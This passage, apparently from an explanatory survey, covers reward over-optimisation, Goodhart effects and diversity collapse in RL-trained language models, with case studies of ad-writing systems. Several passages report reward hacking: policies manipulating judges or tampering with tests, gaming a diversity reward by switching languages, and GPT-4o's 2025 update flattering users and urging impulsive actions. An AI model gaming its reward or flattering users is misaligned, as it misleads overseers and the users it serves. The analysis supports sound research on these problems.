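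Catastrophic Goodhart is also impossible if the reward is bounded, as a predicted conversion rate is, because it lies between 0 and 1. Dividing the predicted rate by a very small baseline rate could still produce extreme rewards. GRPO limits their influence, because no response in a group of eight can have an advantage above 2.65, but it still reinforces the outlier. Bounded rewards can still fail in the other ways, including omission.

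### Rewards as compressed descriptions

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to unify these mechanisms in what they call the proxy compression hypothesis. What people want from a response depends on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. A reward compresses these into one number, so very different responses can get the same score. A program that checks only answers gives the same score to a valid proof and a fabricated one that reaches the right answer. Adding several rewards compresses them again, as when a correct answer in the wrong format and a wrong answer in the right format both scored 2.

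Under a KL penalty, the best policy keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for any two responses with equal rewards, so compression alone does not explain why a policy moves toward the worse one. Amplification, the survey's second element, explains this shift. Optimisation favours whatever earns a high score most easily, and a fabricated argument is often easier to produce reliably than a valid one. The third element is co-adaptation, in which the policy and its evaluator adjust to each other during training and may come to share blind spots instead of removing them.

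The survey sorts the resulting hacks by what the policy exploits. The policy may exploit surface features such as length and flattery, or skip the reasoning that should support an answer. More capable models may manipulate the judge, or tamper with the tests and tools that produce the score. The hypothesis is useful for organising known failures, but it gives no curve or threshold for predicting when one will begin.

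### Where a proxy can safely be pushed

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem assumes that improving one attribute uses up something another depends on, and that optimisation runs to its limit. Either assumption can fail. Accurate product facts may help sell boots, in which case a conversion reward would protect accuracy without measuring it. And a short run with a strong KL penalty does not reach the limit.

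They also show that an incomplete proxy can be safe for small changes. If the proxy contains the attributes where a little more of the resource would add the most value, and the optimiser wastes nothing, any sufficiently small improvement in the proxy also improves true value. In the ad that starts with 80 per cent delivery terms, extra space is worth 1.58 per unit for persuasion or facts and 0.56 for delivery, so rewarding persuasion and facts is right at first. Once the space is split evenly, extra space is worth the same for all three, and the designer has to stop or change the reward. The designer could also hold the omitted attributes constant, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain, but this requires measuring them.

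Changing the reward as training proceeds also helps in Gao and colleagues' model. Suppose a developer divides a run of distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh data before each one. If α and γ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gain is

R = d(α − γ log d + γ log k)

The peak is then k times as far out and k times as high. This scaling can't hold for large k, and the researchers did not test it. The regressional loss also stays the same, because new data of the same kind are just as noisy.

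For a single round, Aouad and colleagues' result suggests letting the divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It does not give a safe value for a particular reward model. Their theory and experiments allow for random errors in the preference labels, but not for labels that differ systematically from what people want. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gap between proxy and true reward depends on the inverse of the KL coefficient and on the proxy's mean squared error, but it assumes the proxy has no systematic bias, which is false for a predictor that overrates urgent wording in every ad.

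Staying close to the reference policy does not always prevent the true reward from falling. In a second version of the five-output model, the proxy's largest error was on a response that the starting policy already wrote often, and even a search confined to a narrow family of policies lowered the true reward from 0.31 to 0.04. Some errors, however, do no harm. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) finds that an error's effect depends on the starting policy and the training updates as well as on the proxy, and that measures of reward-model quality that account for this usually predict the trained model's performance better than plain ranking accuracy. A developer therefore has to test a reward model on the kinds of text that the particular policy will produce as it trains.

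## Why diversity falls

Diversity is a property of a set of responses, so a reward that scores one response at a time can't measure it. Such a reward gives an ad for hiking boots the same score whether the policy writes it once or for every customer. This makes diversity harder to add to a reward than a property of a single response, such as whether an ad includes delivery terms.

A policy's expected reward, which averages over its responses, doesn't measure how varied those responses are. Suppose five ads all score 0.7. A policy that always writes the first ad has an expected reward of 0.7, and so does one that writes each ad a fifth of the time. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that the reward can improve and every output can look good while the policy undergoes mode collapse, in which its outputs concentrate on a few high-reward patterns.

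Diversity can affect training only through something that depends on more than one response. A developer can score a group of responses to one prompt, or a batch covering many prompts, as Baidu does when it penalises phrases that recur across ads. The KL penalty also depends on the whole distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the identity

−KL(π, π_ref) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log π_ref(y)

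where H is the entropy, which is zero if the policy always gives the same response and highest if all responses are equally likely. The penalty therefore favours spread, but it also favours text that was already likely under the reference policy.

### Words, meanings and prompts

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) uses three measures of diversity that researchers still rely on. Lexical diversity is the number of distinct word sequences, adjusted for length. Semantic diversity is the average distance between responses after a neural network has turned each one into a vector. Logical diversity depends on how often sentences from different responses contradict or imply one another.

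Kirk and colleagues applied each diversity measure to 16 responses to the same prompt, and also to a set with one response from each of 500 prompts. Diversity can be high in one set and low in the other. An ad-writing model might produce one fixed ad per product, each unlike the others, or it might rotate the same ten openings for every product. A GRPO group contains responses to only one prompt, so a diversity score computed within the group would not detect openings repeated across products.

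Text can vary in wording without varying in meaning. In mathematics, for example, two solutions may share few words but use the same method. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) lists training methods that encourage diversity by favouring unlikely text, distance between vectors or low word overlap. A model can reduce word overlap by rephrasing one solution.

### How a small gap becomes a large share

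Suppose the reference policy uses ten openings equally often, and one scores 0.1 higher than the other nine. The best KL-penalised policy uses the favoured opening exp(0.1/β) times as often as each of the others, so that opening's share is exp(0.1/β) / (exp(0.1/β) + 9).

| Setting | Share of favoured opening | Chance that two ads open differently | Average score above that of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
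| Reference policy | 10% | 90% | 0.010 |
| β = 0.05 | 45% | 76% | 0.045 |
| β = 0.05, weight doubled | 86% | 26% | 0.086 |
| β = 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.100 |

The score can rise by at most 0.09, and achieving the full increase removes nearly all the variety. The result would be the same if the 0.1 were a prediction error. In GRPO, however, dividing by the standard deviation would cancel the doubled weight.

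The KL penalty technically always prevents complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every response possible under the reference policy keeps some probability at the optimum. But that probability can be very small. At β = 0.01, each of the other nine openings would appear about once in 22,000 ads.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that collapse often comes from optimising the training objective correctly. At a β of 0.001, which they call common, a reward gap of 0.1 makes one response more than 10⁴³ times as likely as another that was equally likely under the reference policy. When every correct answer earns the same reward, the optimum keeps the reference policy's ratios between them at any β, so a method that was 99 times as common as another stays so.

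Their remedy changes the reward instead of the penalty. It adjusts the reward of every response that scores above a threshold to offset differences in probability under the reference policy, so that all these responses become equally likely. If all ten openings pass the threshold, each keeps a 10 per cent share, and the designer gives up the extra 0.09. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also locates the cause in the objective and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. Its method divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads the policy to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. If nine openings score 0.5 and one scores 0.6, the best opening gets 12 per cent.

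### What the experiments found

Kirk and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first by imitating example summaries (supervised fine-tuning) and then by PPO against a reward model. PPO improved the summaries but greatly reduced lexical and semantic diversity among responses to the same post. Diversity across posts fell only slightly, and logical diversity hardly changed. Picking the best of 16 samples with the same reward model did not reduce lexical or semantic diversity across posts, so the reward model alone can't explain that part of the loss. They found no meaningful differences in early tests on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short texts.

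In their experiment, a larger KL penalty made the summaries worse and less varied, which goes against the table of openings. A strong enough penalty should bring the policy back to the fine-tuned model, which was more varied, so the cause is probably how PPO training proceeded. Training may have responded more to the part of the penalty that favours likely text than to the part that favours variety, but the experiment did not test this.

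*SMART* (Jonason, Casini and Sturm, 2025) used GRPO to train a model that writes piano pieces, with a predictor of listeners' enjoyment as the reward. After 200 iterations at β = 0.04, 14 listeners rated its pieces about 1.2 points higher than the original model's on a ten-point scale. The researchers then tried training for 1,000 iterations, and for 1,000 iterations with a more aggressive setup in which β was zero. Predicted enjoyment rose further, and the pieces became more alike.

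The evidence for that convergence is a picture in which Jonason and colleagues averaged the notes of 1,000 pieces over time. The average is a blur if the pieces differ and a clear pattern if they share notes. The patterns grew clearer with each step up in optimisation. The study reports no diversity score for the pieces. Listeners heard only the 200-iteration model, so it is unknown whether they would have liked individual pieces from later iterations less.

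More recent measurements suggest that much of the loss can happen before reinforcement learning begins. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an open model family with published checkpoints from every training stage. They collected 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives changes in semantic diversity as percentages of the base model's. Its second stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

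| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from the outputs of only two other models, which may be why it lost so much diversity in the first stage. Its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty and still slightly increased diversity. This fits the case of equal rewards, because a checker that gives a reward of 1 for any correct answer does not favour one correct answer over another, whereas a learned reward nearly always scores one slightly higher.

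Diversity can fall even when rewards are equal. On grade-school mathematics, reinforcement learning reduced the Instruct version's diversity by an amount equal to 37 per cent of the base model's. A method that the policy already favours appears in more groups, so training may reinforce it more often. The formula for the optimum leaves out this effect. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that, in training on checkable answers, accuracy on one attempt often rises while the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds falls.

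The Olmo results also show why word counts can be a misleading measure of diversity. On story prompts, the Think version's wording became more varied (lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80), while its stories became more similar in meaning (semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

### When narrowing is an improvement

Some diversity is lost because training removes mistakes. If a question has one right answer, variety among wrong answers is worth little. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time and spreads its errors over four other answers is more diverse than one that is right 95 per cent of the time, but it performs worse.

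To find how much of the fall in diversity came from removing errors, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all responses and then among correct ones only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10 per cent of the fall remained among correct responses, so nearly all of it came from removing errors. The share that remained was 38 per cent on another programming set, 57 to 64 per cent on mathematics, and 83 per cent on instructions with checkable requirements.

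Losing diversity among correct responses can still be harmful. Two Olmo versions were both right about 49 per cent of the time on algebra problems, but one had twice the diversity among its correct answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the more diverse version's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the other. On questions built around popular misconceptions, this method made every model less accurate, because the most common answer was often the misconception.

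*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) reports that, in small board games, models fine-tuned on example moves often lost more entropy than their accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves per position preserved more variety at similar performance. The training was supervised, but the results show that a gain in accuracy does not require all the diversity loss that comes with it.

For open-ended writing, whether the loss of diversity matters depends on how many outputs one person sees. Both final Olmo versions won more than 97 per cent of story comparisons with the base model, even though their semantic diversity had fallen by 63 per cent. Someone who reads one story is better off, but someone who reads twenty may not be. The same applies to people who see a shop's ads every day.

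### Whether narrow policies exploit rewards faster

Over-optimisation can reduce diversity, and low diversity might in turn speed up over-optimisation. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, trained Qwen3-14B by DPO with three values of β, where a larger β holds the model closer to its reference policy. They then trained each version further on the average score of three small reward models, using accuracy on grade-school mathematics as the true reward. Their Goodhart gap at step t is

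gap(t) = proxy(t) / |proxy(0)| − true(t) / |true(0)|

If the proxy rises from 2 to 3 while accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.6, they are at 1.5 and 0.75 times their earlier values, so the gap is 0.75. The positive gaps in each run summed to 31.1, 43.0 and 145.8 for β values of 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38. Responses were also more alike at higher β, and the reward models disagreed more about them. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that caution in the first stage left a narrow policy, which then had fewer ways to improve without exploiting errors in the reward.

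The reported rank correlation between β and the total gap is 1.0, but it is calculated from only three conditions. Three values can fall in six orders, so this order would occur by chance with probability 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the paper's claimed significance level of below 0.05.

A narrow policy may well be easier to push into a reward model's errors, but this study is weak evidence for that. Entropy before the second stage was almost the same in all three versions, at 0.81 to 0.82, and the high-β version gained a little entropy during that stage. The gap was negative for most of training, meaning that the proxy had done worse than accuracy relative to its start, and the totals ignore those periods. At low β the gap reached −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. The second-stage penalty also grew with β, so the runs differed in more than their starting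 policies. The paper states that entropy falls as β rises, but its proof reaches the opposite conclusion, which matches the table of openings.

### Rewarding quality and difference together

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, put diversity directly into the reward. Their method, Darling, uses a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing. With n responses in a group,

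Div(yᵢ) = (1/(n − 1)) Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over the other responses

reward(yᵢ) = quality(yᵢ) × Div(yᵢ)

where d is 1 if the meanings differ and 0 if they match. Here is how this would work for four ads.

| Ad | Main message | Quality | Diversity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waterproof | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 2 | Waterproof | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | Comfortable | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Free returns | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |

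Rewarding quality alone would reinforce the first two ads. Multiplying quality by diversity reinforces the last two instead, until the waterproof message is rare enough to receive full credit again. Multiplying also gives an ad with zero quality no reward, whereas adding the two scores would reward it for being unusual.

The product has two weak points. If all four ads have the same message, every reward is zero and the policy gets no learning signal from the group, so the method can't restore variety once a prompt's outputs have fully collapsed. The product also favours duplicates when quality is negative. Being a duplicate raises the reward for a response with a quality of −1 from −1 to −0.67. Many reward models give negative scores, so a developer has to shift them first.

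The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 user prompts, using a learned reward model to score quality. They also tested the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Darling normally omits.

| Training | Distinct answers | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| GRPO without the division | 2.28 | 94.1% | 52.6% |
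| Darling with the division | 3.35 | 94.9% | 51.6% |
| Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |

GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by 61 per cent, but the word-sequence measure fell by only about one point, so a developer who tracked only wording would have missed the loss. Darling more than restored the original variety and had the highest win rate. GRPO without the division had a win rate of 52.6 per cent, so omitting the division accounts for 3.9 points of Darling's 6.5-point lead over GRPO, but the diversity gain needed both changes.

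The count of distinct answers isn't fully independent of the reward either, because its benchmark comes from the same earlier work as the human annotations that Li and colleagues used to train Darling's classifier. Win rates judged by GPT-4o were higher, so at least the extra variety did not come from worse answers.

Adding the two scores after putting them on a common scale worked nearly as well as multiplying them, giving 5.23 distinct answers and a win rate of 53.2 per cent. The choice of diversity measure mattered more. When the team rewarded unusual four-word sequences instead of different meanings, the number of distinct answers was only 3.59. In mathematics, the policy exploited that reward by switching languages or adding comments about how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt accuracy was 22.5 per cent, compared with 23.4 for GRPO and 26.9 for Darling.

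### Treating the reward as uncertain

A diversity score pays for difference even when nobody wants it. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, object that such bonuses can rank a varied policy above one with higher average reward. They argue that variety is useful because the designer does not know exactly which reward is right. Their method draws a reward function at random from a set of plausible ones, samples several responses, and counts only the best response under that function:

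objective = average over reward functions of max( R(y₁), …, R(yₙ) )

Suppose half of all customers respond only to ads about price and half only to ads about durability, and the objective is the chance that at least one of two sampled ads suits the customer. A policy that always writes about price scores 50 per cent, while one that writes each kind half the time scores 75 per cent. Averaging the scores of single ads would give both policies 50 per cent, so it would not favour variety. The paper proves more generally that when the reward functions are equally likely, each is satisfied by a different response, and at least two responses are sampled, the unique best policy gives each of those responses the same probability.

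The objective can also specify uneven mixtures, which a weighted sum without a KL penalty cannot. If 70 per cent of customers care about price and the objective samples two ads, the best policy writes about price 70 per cent of the time. However, the designer has to supply the 70 per cent figure, just as a designer using Darling has to supply a measure of difference.

With a 70/30 split, a customer who sees only one ad gets a suitable one 58 per cent of the time under the mixed policy, compared with 70 per cent if every ad is about price. The mixed policy is better when the same person will see several ads, or when someone can choose among the ads before they run.

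## A conversion metric in the reward: advertising text

Baidu's ad-writing system combines most of the methods described so far. Wang and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards, so their results show how the other scores changed when predicted sales were added to the reward.

They start from the constrained problem mentioned earlier:

maximise CTCVR(y), subject to quality(y) ≥ τ_q and diversity(y) ≥ τ_d

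where y is the ad and the two thresholds are the lowest acceptable scores. Wang and colleagues publish neither the form of the single reward that softens these constraints, f(CTCVR, quality, diversity), nor any weights.

### What the reward contains

The quality reward has a structural part, which covers length and format, and a semantic part, which covers relevance to the product, factual correctness and avoiding risky claims such as exaggerated promises.

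The diversity reward penalises overused phrases. The system counts every sequence of two to ten tokens in the generated ads and lists the most frequent ones. An ad loses a fixed amount, Δd, for each listed sequence it contains. Any part of a phrase is at least as common as the whole phrase, so the system penalises long repetitions much more than short ones. If one frequency threshold applies to all lengths, the penalty is 10Δd for a recycled phrase of five tokens and 45Δd for one of ten.

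The penalty measures only wording, so two ads that make the same promise in different words are not penalised. Wang and colleagues suggest a reward for semantic diversity as future work.

The conversion reward comes from a two-stage predictor. A small open model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns the query and the ad into vectors. A second network predicts CTR and CTCVR from these vectors, using the same early layers for both. Conversion data is scarce, and sharing layers lets the CTCVR prediction benefit from the more plentiful click data. Wang and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictor is.

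### Penalties on single words

Basic GRPO gives every token of an ad the same advantage, but Baidu's full system applies some penalties only to the tokens that cause them:

advantage of a token = advantage of the whole ad − α × (λ₁ if the token is on the blacklist + λ₂ if it belongs to an overused phrase)

Predicted conversion, relevance and correctness still apply to the ad as a whole, because no single word determines them.

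Suppose the best ad in a group has an advantage of 1.67 and αλ₂ is 0.5. The tokens in its overused phrase then have an advantage of 1.17, while the other tokens keep 1.67. The phrase still becomes more likely, but more slowly. αλ₂ would have to exceed 1.67 for the update from this ad to make the phrase less likely.

If all five ads in a group contain the same overused phrase, a penalty on whole ads lowers every score equally and doesn't change the advantages. The word-level penalty still applies because it isn't compared with the rest of the group. This makes it most useful when the policy has already started to repeat itself.

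### What the conversion reward changed

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data from 400,000 real search ads. They compared five versions, each adding one element to the previous version. These are the scores at step 150.

| Version | Structural quality | Predicted CTCVR | Diversity | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural quality only | 0.937 | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversion reward added | 0.834 | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
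| Diversity reward added | 0.824 | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality reward added | 0.812 | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| Word-level penalties (full system) | 0.815 | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

The conversion reward multiplied predicted CTCVR by 3.5, from about one conversion per 780 impressions to one per 220. Diversity fell by 56 per cent and semantic quality by 25 per cent, and the reward included neither at that point. Structural quality fell by 11 per cent even though the reward did include it. It did not recover in the later versions, although Wang and colleagues describe it as maintained.

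Adding the diversity reward raised diversity to 0.894, well above its level before the conversion reward was added. Semantic quality fell slightly further, so the ads had become more varied in wording but not more relevant or correct. Semantic quality recovered only when it was rewarded directly.

Both fixes reduced the predicted gain in conversion, which was originally 0.322 percentage points. Adding the diversity reward lowered it by 0.130 points and adding the semantic reward lowered it by another 0.136, leaving 0.056, or 17 per cent of the original gain. The full system, which also used word-level penalties, kept 0.075 points, or 23 per cent. The reduction from each reward might have been different if Wang and colleagues had added them in the other order.

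Some of this loss may be due to slower learning. Wang and colleagues report that predicted conversion rose more slowly with each added reward, which is expected when more rewards share the same advantage. A comparison at step 150 can't show whether the full system would have caught up with more training.

### A real trade-off or a fooled predictor

The conversion-heavy version may have written ads that sold more. A promise of fast, certain weight loss may persuade people because it exaggerates. If so, the predictor was right, and much of the gain came from claims that Baidu does not want to publish. Semantic quality includes avoiding risky claims, so the full system's rate would then be lower because its ads were more honest.

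But the predictor may have been wrong. It was trained on ads that people had already seen, and Baidu's screening would have kept many of the worst claims out of those data. As the policy moved toward such claims, it would have produced text that was rare in the predictor's training data, as in extremal Goodhart. Causal Goodhart is also possible, if the predictor gave high scores to phrases that successful advertisers happen to use.

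Wang and colleagues report only a combined score for semantic quality. Separate scores for its parts would have helped to choose between these explanations. A real gain in sales would be plausible if the ads had mainly become riskier, but much harder to believe if they had mainly become less relevant, since an ad that doesn't match the search should seldom sell more.

The predicted gain is large enough to raise doubt. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* reports live tests at Alibaba in which titles from a model with no special training had a click-through rate 9.8 per cent below that of human-written titles. Titles from the best trained model had a rate 4.8 per cent above that of human-written titles, and so about 16 per cent above that of the first model. The gain predicted at Baidu from the conversion reward was 252 per cent. The comparison is only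 suggestive, because clicks and conversions can respond differently to wording.

Wang and colleagues report no live test of the conversion-heavy version, so its predicted gain could be wholly real, partly real or false. A test could have settled the question without much traffic. If the true rates were 0.128 and 0.450 per cent, a standard sample-size calculation gives about 4,400 impressions for each version. Baidu would have had to withhold ads that broke its rules, but testing the rest would still have shown whether the predictions held for them.

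The ablation has other limits. Without the weights, we can't tell whether the conversion reward had such a large effect because it conflicts with quality or because its weight was large. Wang and colleagues also report no repeated runs, which matters most for the word-level penalties. These raised semantic quality by 0.004 and structural quality by 0.003, differences that could easily be due to chance.

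The diversity scores are also hard to interpret. They come from the training reward, so they show that the policy avoided the listed phrases but not that readers would find the ads more varied. The published formula only subtracts penalties, so no score should exceed zero, yet all of them are positive. The team may have subtracted the penalties from 1, but the paper does not explain this. If so, adding the conversion reward raised the total penalty from 0.522 to 0.789, an increase of 51 per cent. The same change is a 56 per cent fall in the diversity score, so the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The paper also does not explain why the full system scores 0.965 in the ablation but 0.82 in the comparison with Baidu's older systems.

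### The system Baidu deployed

Wang and colleagues tested the full system on live traffic. They compared it with an older production model trained on past ads with high click-through rates, and with a version of Qwen3-8B trained to imitate selected ads, whose output was then filtered.

| System | Ads passing compliance screening | Diversity | Change in live CTCVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older production model | 73.00% | 0.75 | – |
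| Supervised model with filtering | 82.70% | 0.72 | +5.25% |
| Full reinforcement-learning system | 93.98% | 0.82 | +9.19% |

The lift over the supervised model is about 3.7 per cent. Wang and colleagues call the improvement statistically significant but give no confidence interval, test length or number of impressions. The share of ads that failed compliance screening fell from 17.3 per cent under the supervised model to 6.0 per cent. This is good evidence that quality did not suffer, because the result comes from the screening system that Baidu uses for its advertising platform.

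Human judges also preferred the full system when they compared 300 pairs of ads for correctness and natural expression, without knowing which model wrote each ad. They rated the full system's ad better in 49 per cent of pairs, the same in 42 per cent and worse in 9 per cent. This suggests that the individual ads were good, but judges who see one pair at a time cannot notice a phrase that recurs across hundreds of ads.

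The live lift shows that the full system worked, but not how much the conversion reward contributed, because no live version had the quality and diversity rewards without it. The lift also does not show how accurate the predictions were. The full system's predicted CTCVR was 59 per cent higher than that of the version trained on structure alone, but that version was never run live, and the paper gives no predicted rates for the two models that ran live.

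### Training on clicks

Other companies have mostly used clicks in the reward. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* describes a 2019 system by Hughes and colleagues that used self-critical reinforcement learning, in which a sampled text is rewarded only for beating the predicted click-through rate of the model's own default output. By 2021, according to Wang and colleagues, a system called UMPG was combining a click reward with rewards for writing quality and faithfulness to the product. Baidu was therefore not the first to combine rewards for ad text, but its use of predicted conversions brought the reward closer to what advertisers pay for.

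*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* shows that even real clicks can be a poor training signal. Alibaba first trained a model on 50,000 pairs in which a generated title had received a higher click-through rate than the human-written one. In a new live test, the model's titles beat the human-written ones on only 42.1 per cent of items. Many of the training pairs came from items with few views, where luck often decided which title won. A model trained on items with at most 100 views picked the better title 52.3 per cent of the time, compared with 57.6 per cent for one trained on items with more than 500.

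The team then ran each comparison twice, with identical titles and equal traffic, and halved the weight of any pair in which the same title did not win both times. It also gave more weight to larger differences, collected ten times as many pairs, and generated its candidates by imitating a varied set of successful titles. The new model won on 60.2 per cent of items and raised click-through rates by 4.76 per cent. After full deployment the gain was 1.11 per cent. Varied candidates improved the training data, apart from any effect they had on readers.

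Meta's ad writer, AdLlama, learned from the click-based reward model described earlier. It maximised

click score − β × KL(policy, reference policy) − α × length

Jiang and colleagues added the length term because the model tended to write overly long ads. No reward term measured accuracy or diversity. The quality safeguards were the KL penalty, the choice of an early version of the model, and the advertisers, who saw the suggestions and could select, edit or ignore them.

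In the ten-week US field test in early 2024, Jiang and colleagues randomly gave each advertiser either AdLlama or the model that only imitated curated ads. Both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the comparison isolates the effect of reinforcement learning better than Baidu's does. They counted clicks and impressions on all of each advertiser's ads that asked for an immediate response, including ads that used none of the model's suggestions.

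Click-through rates rose from roughly 3.1 to 3.3 per cent, a relative lift of 6.7 per cent. The reported standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 13 per cent for that lift. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more text variations, an average of 19.9 against 16.8, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so some of the lift may have come from having more texts to choose from.

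The number of variations is a poor measure of diversity, because twenty texts can all make the same appeal. Jiang and colleagues did not report how varied the texts were, how accurate they were, or whether more people bought anything. They acknowledge that performance may conflict with creativity, and leave the diversity of ads across the platform to future work. Their result shows that a click reward can work with real users, but not whether a loss like Baidu's occurred.

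### A case with published weights

The Chinese retailer JD.com has published the weights that Baidu left out. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *CutAgent*, trained a model to write plans for short advertising videos. A plan sets the order of scenes, such as a close-up or a customer review, along with rules for the script, voice and music. Its reward is

0.60 × predicted click level + 0.25 × format + 0.15 × diversity

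The click predictor sorts plans into low, middle and high levels, which earn 0, 0.4 and 1. Moving from low to middle adds 0.24 to the total reward, and moving from middle to high adds 0.36. A complete loss of diversity lowers it by only 0.15, so a higher click level always outweighs any gain in variety. When all eight plans in a group fall into the same level, however, the click reward has no effect on the advantages, and only format and diversity determine which plans the training reinforces. This may happen often, because the middle level contains 60 per cent of past ads.

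The predictor gave the correct level for 76.9 per cent of held-out examples, compared with about 60 per cent for always choosing the middle level. In a one-week live test on 430 products, reinforcement learning raised the click-through rate from 1.76 to 2.05 per cent. None of the six quality scores fell, even though the reward did not include them. Coverage of the product's selling points, for example, rose from 87.3 to 88.8 out of 100.

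So a reward dominated by predicted clicks does not always damage quality. Huang and colleagues had already trained the model to imitate the most successful fifth of past ads, and they used a KL penalty and a single pass through the data, any of which may have helped. They did not train a version on clicks alone, so the contribution of the other two rewards is unknown. They report no diversity score for the finished plans, and their diversity reward compares only plans for the same product, so it would not detect a formula reused across products.

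### How repetition can lower conversion

Baidu's predictor does not account for ads a person has already seen, so it gives an ad the same score on its fiftieth appearance as on its first. Its scores therefore do not reflect ad fatigue, the drop in response when people see the same or similar ads too often. Less diverse ads can cause fatigue and so reduce the conversions that the reward was meant to increase.

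Repeating an ad usually helps at first, because people need time to notice and understand the message, but further repetition eventually hurts. In the experiments covered by the meta-analysis *Advertising Repetition* (2015), attitudes to an ad were most favourable after about ten exposures.

Moriwaki, Fujita and colleagues (2019), in *Fatigue-Aware Ad Creative Selection*, measured fatigue in a way that connects it directly to diversity. They added up a person's exposures over the past 24 hours and weighted each one by its similarity to the ad about to appear:

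fatigue = Σ (past exposures to an ad) × (its similarity to the new ad)

Someone who has seen an ad three times, and another ad with a similarity of 0.39 to it once, has a fatigue level of 3.39 for the first ad. Ten exposures to ads give a level of 9 if their similarity to the next ad is 0.9, and a level of 3 if it is 0.3. A policy that keeps reusing one pattern therefore tires people even if no two of its ads are identical.

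Moriwaki and colleagues tested the measure for a week on ads that invited lapsed players back to three mobile games. One system chose the ad with the highest predicted click-through rate, and another also allowed for fatigue. Compared with choosing ads at random, the two systems raised click-through rates by 4 and 8 per cent respectively, but the difference between them was significant only at the 10 per cent level. CTCVR rose by 10 and 12 per cent, too close to show that either system was better. The system that allowed for fatigue was clearly better only on total conversions, including those without a click, which it raised by 9 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for the other.

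When ads appeared at random, clicks fell steadily as fatigue rose, but conversions did not follow a simple pattern. Moriwaki and colleagues suggest that people click on new ads out of curiosity, but return to a game only after repeated ads have made the message clear. A loss of ad diversity may therefore reduce clicks more reliably than conversions.

Evidence from ordinary campaigns is harder to interpret. Clayton, in *Don't snooze on creative fatigue*, reports an analysis by Meta, Clayton's employer, in which the likelihood of a purchase dropped to roughly 60 per cent after four exposures. Repetition may not explain all of that drop, because the most interested people buy early and later exposures reach a less interested group. Shaw (2025), in *Creative Fatigue Screening with Path Signatures*, notes that changes in targeting, delivery or auction conditions can also lower an ad's click-through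 rate.

Fatigue alone would probably not have made Baidu's conversion-heavy version sell less than the full system. Suppose its predicted conversion rate of 0.450 per cent was right for a first exposure, and the full system's more varied ads stayed at 0.203 per cent however often people saw them. Repetition would then have to cut the higher rate by 55 per cent before the varied ads sold more. If Clayton's figure means 60 per cent of the original rate, the repetitive ads would still convert at 0.27 per cent. But if their true starting rate was also a quarter lower than predicted, they would convert at about 0.20 per cent, roughly the same as the varied ads.

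## User approval and audience metrics as rewards

As with clicks, developers can train chat assistants on predictions of how users will react, such as whether they will press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add an emoji, keep talking or leave. The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

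The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

### How a new reward weakens an old one

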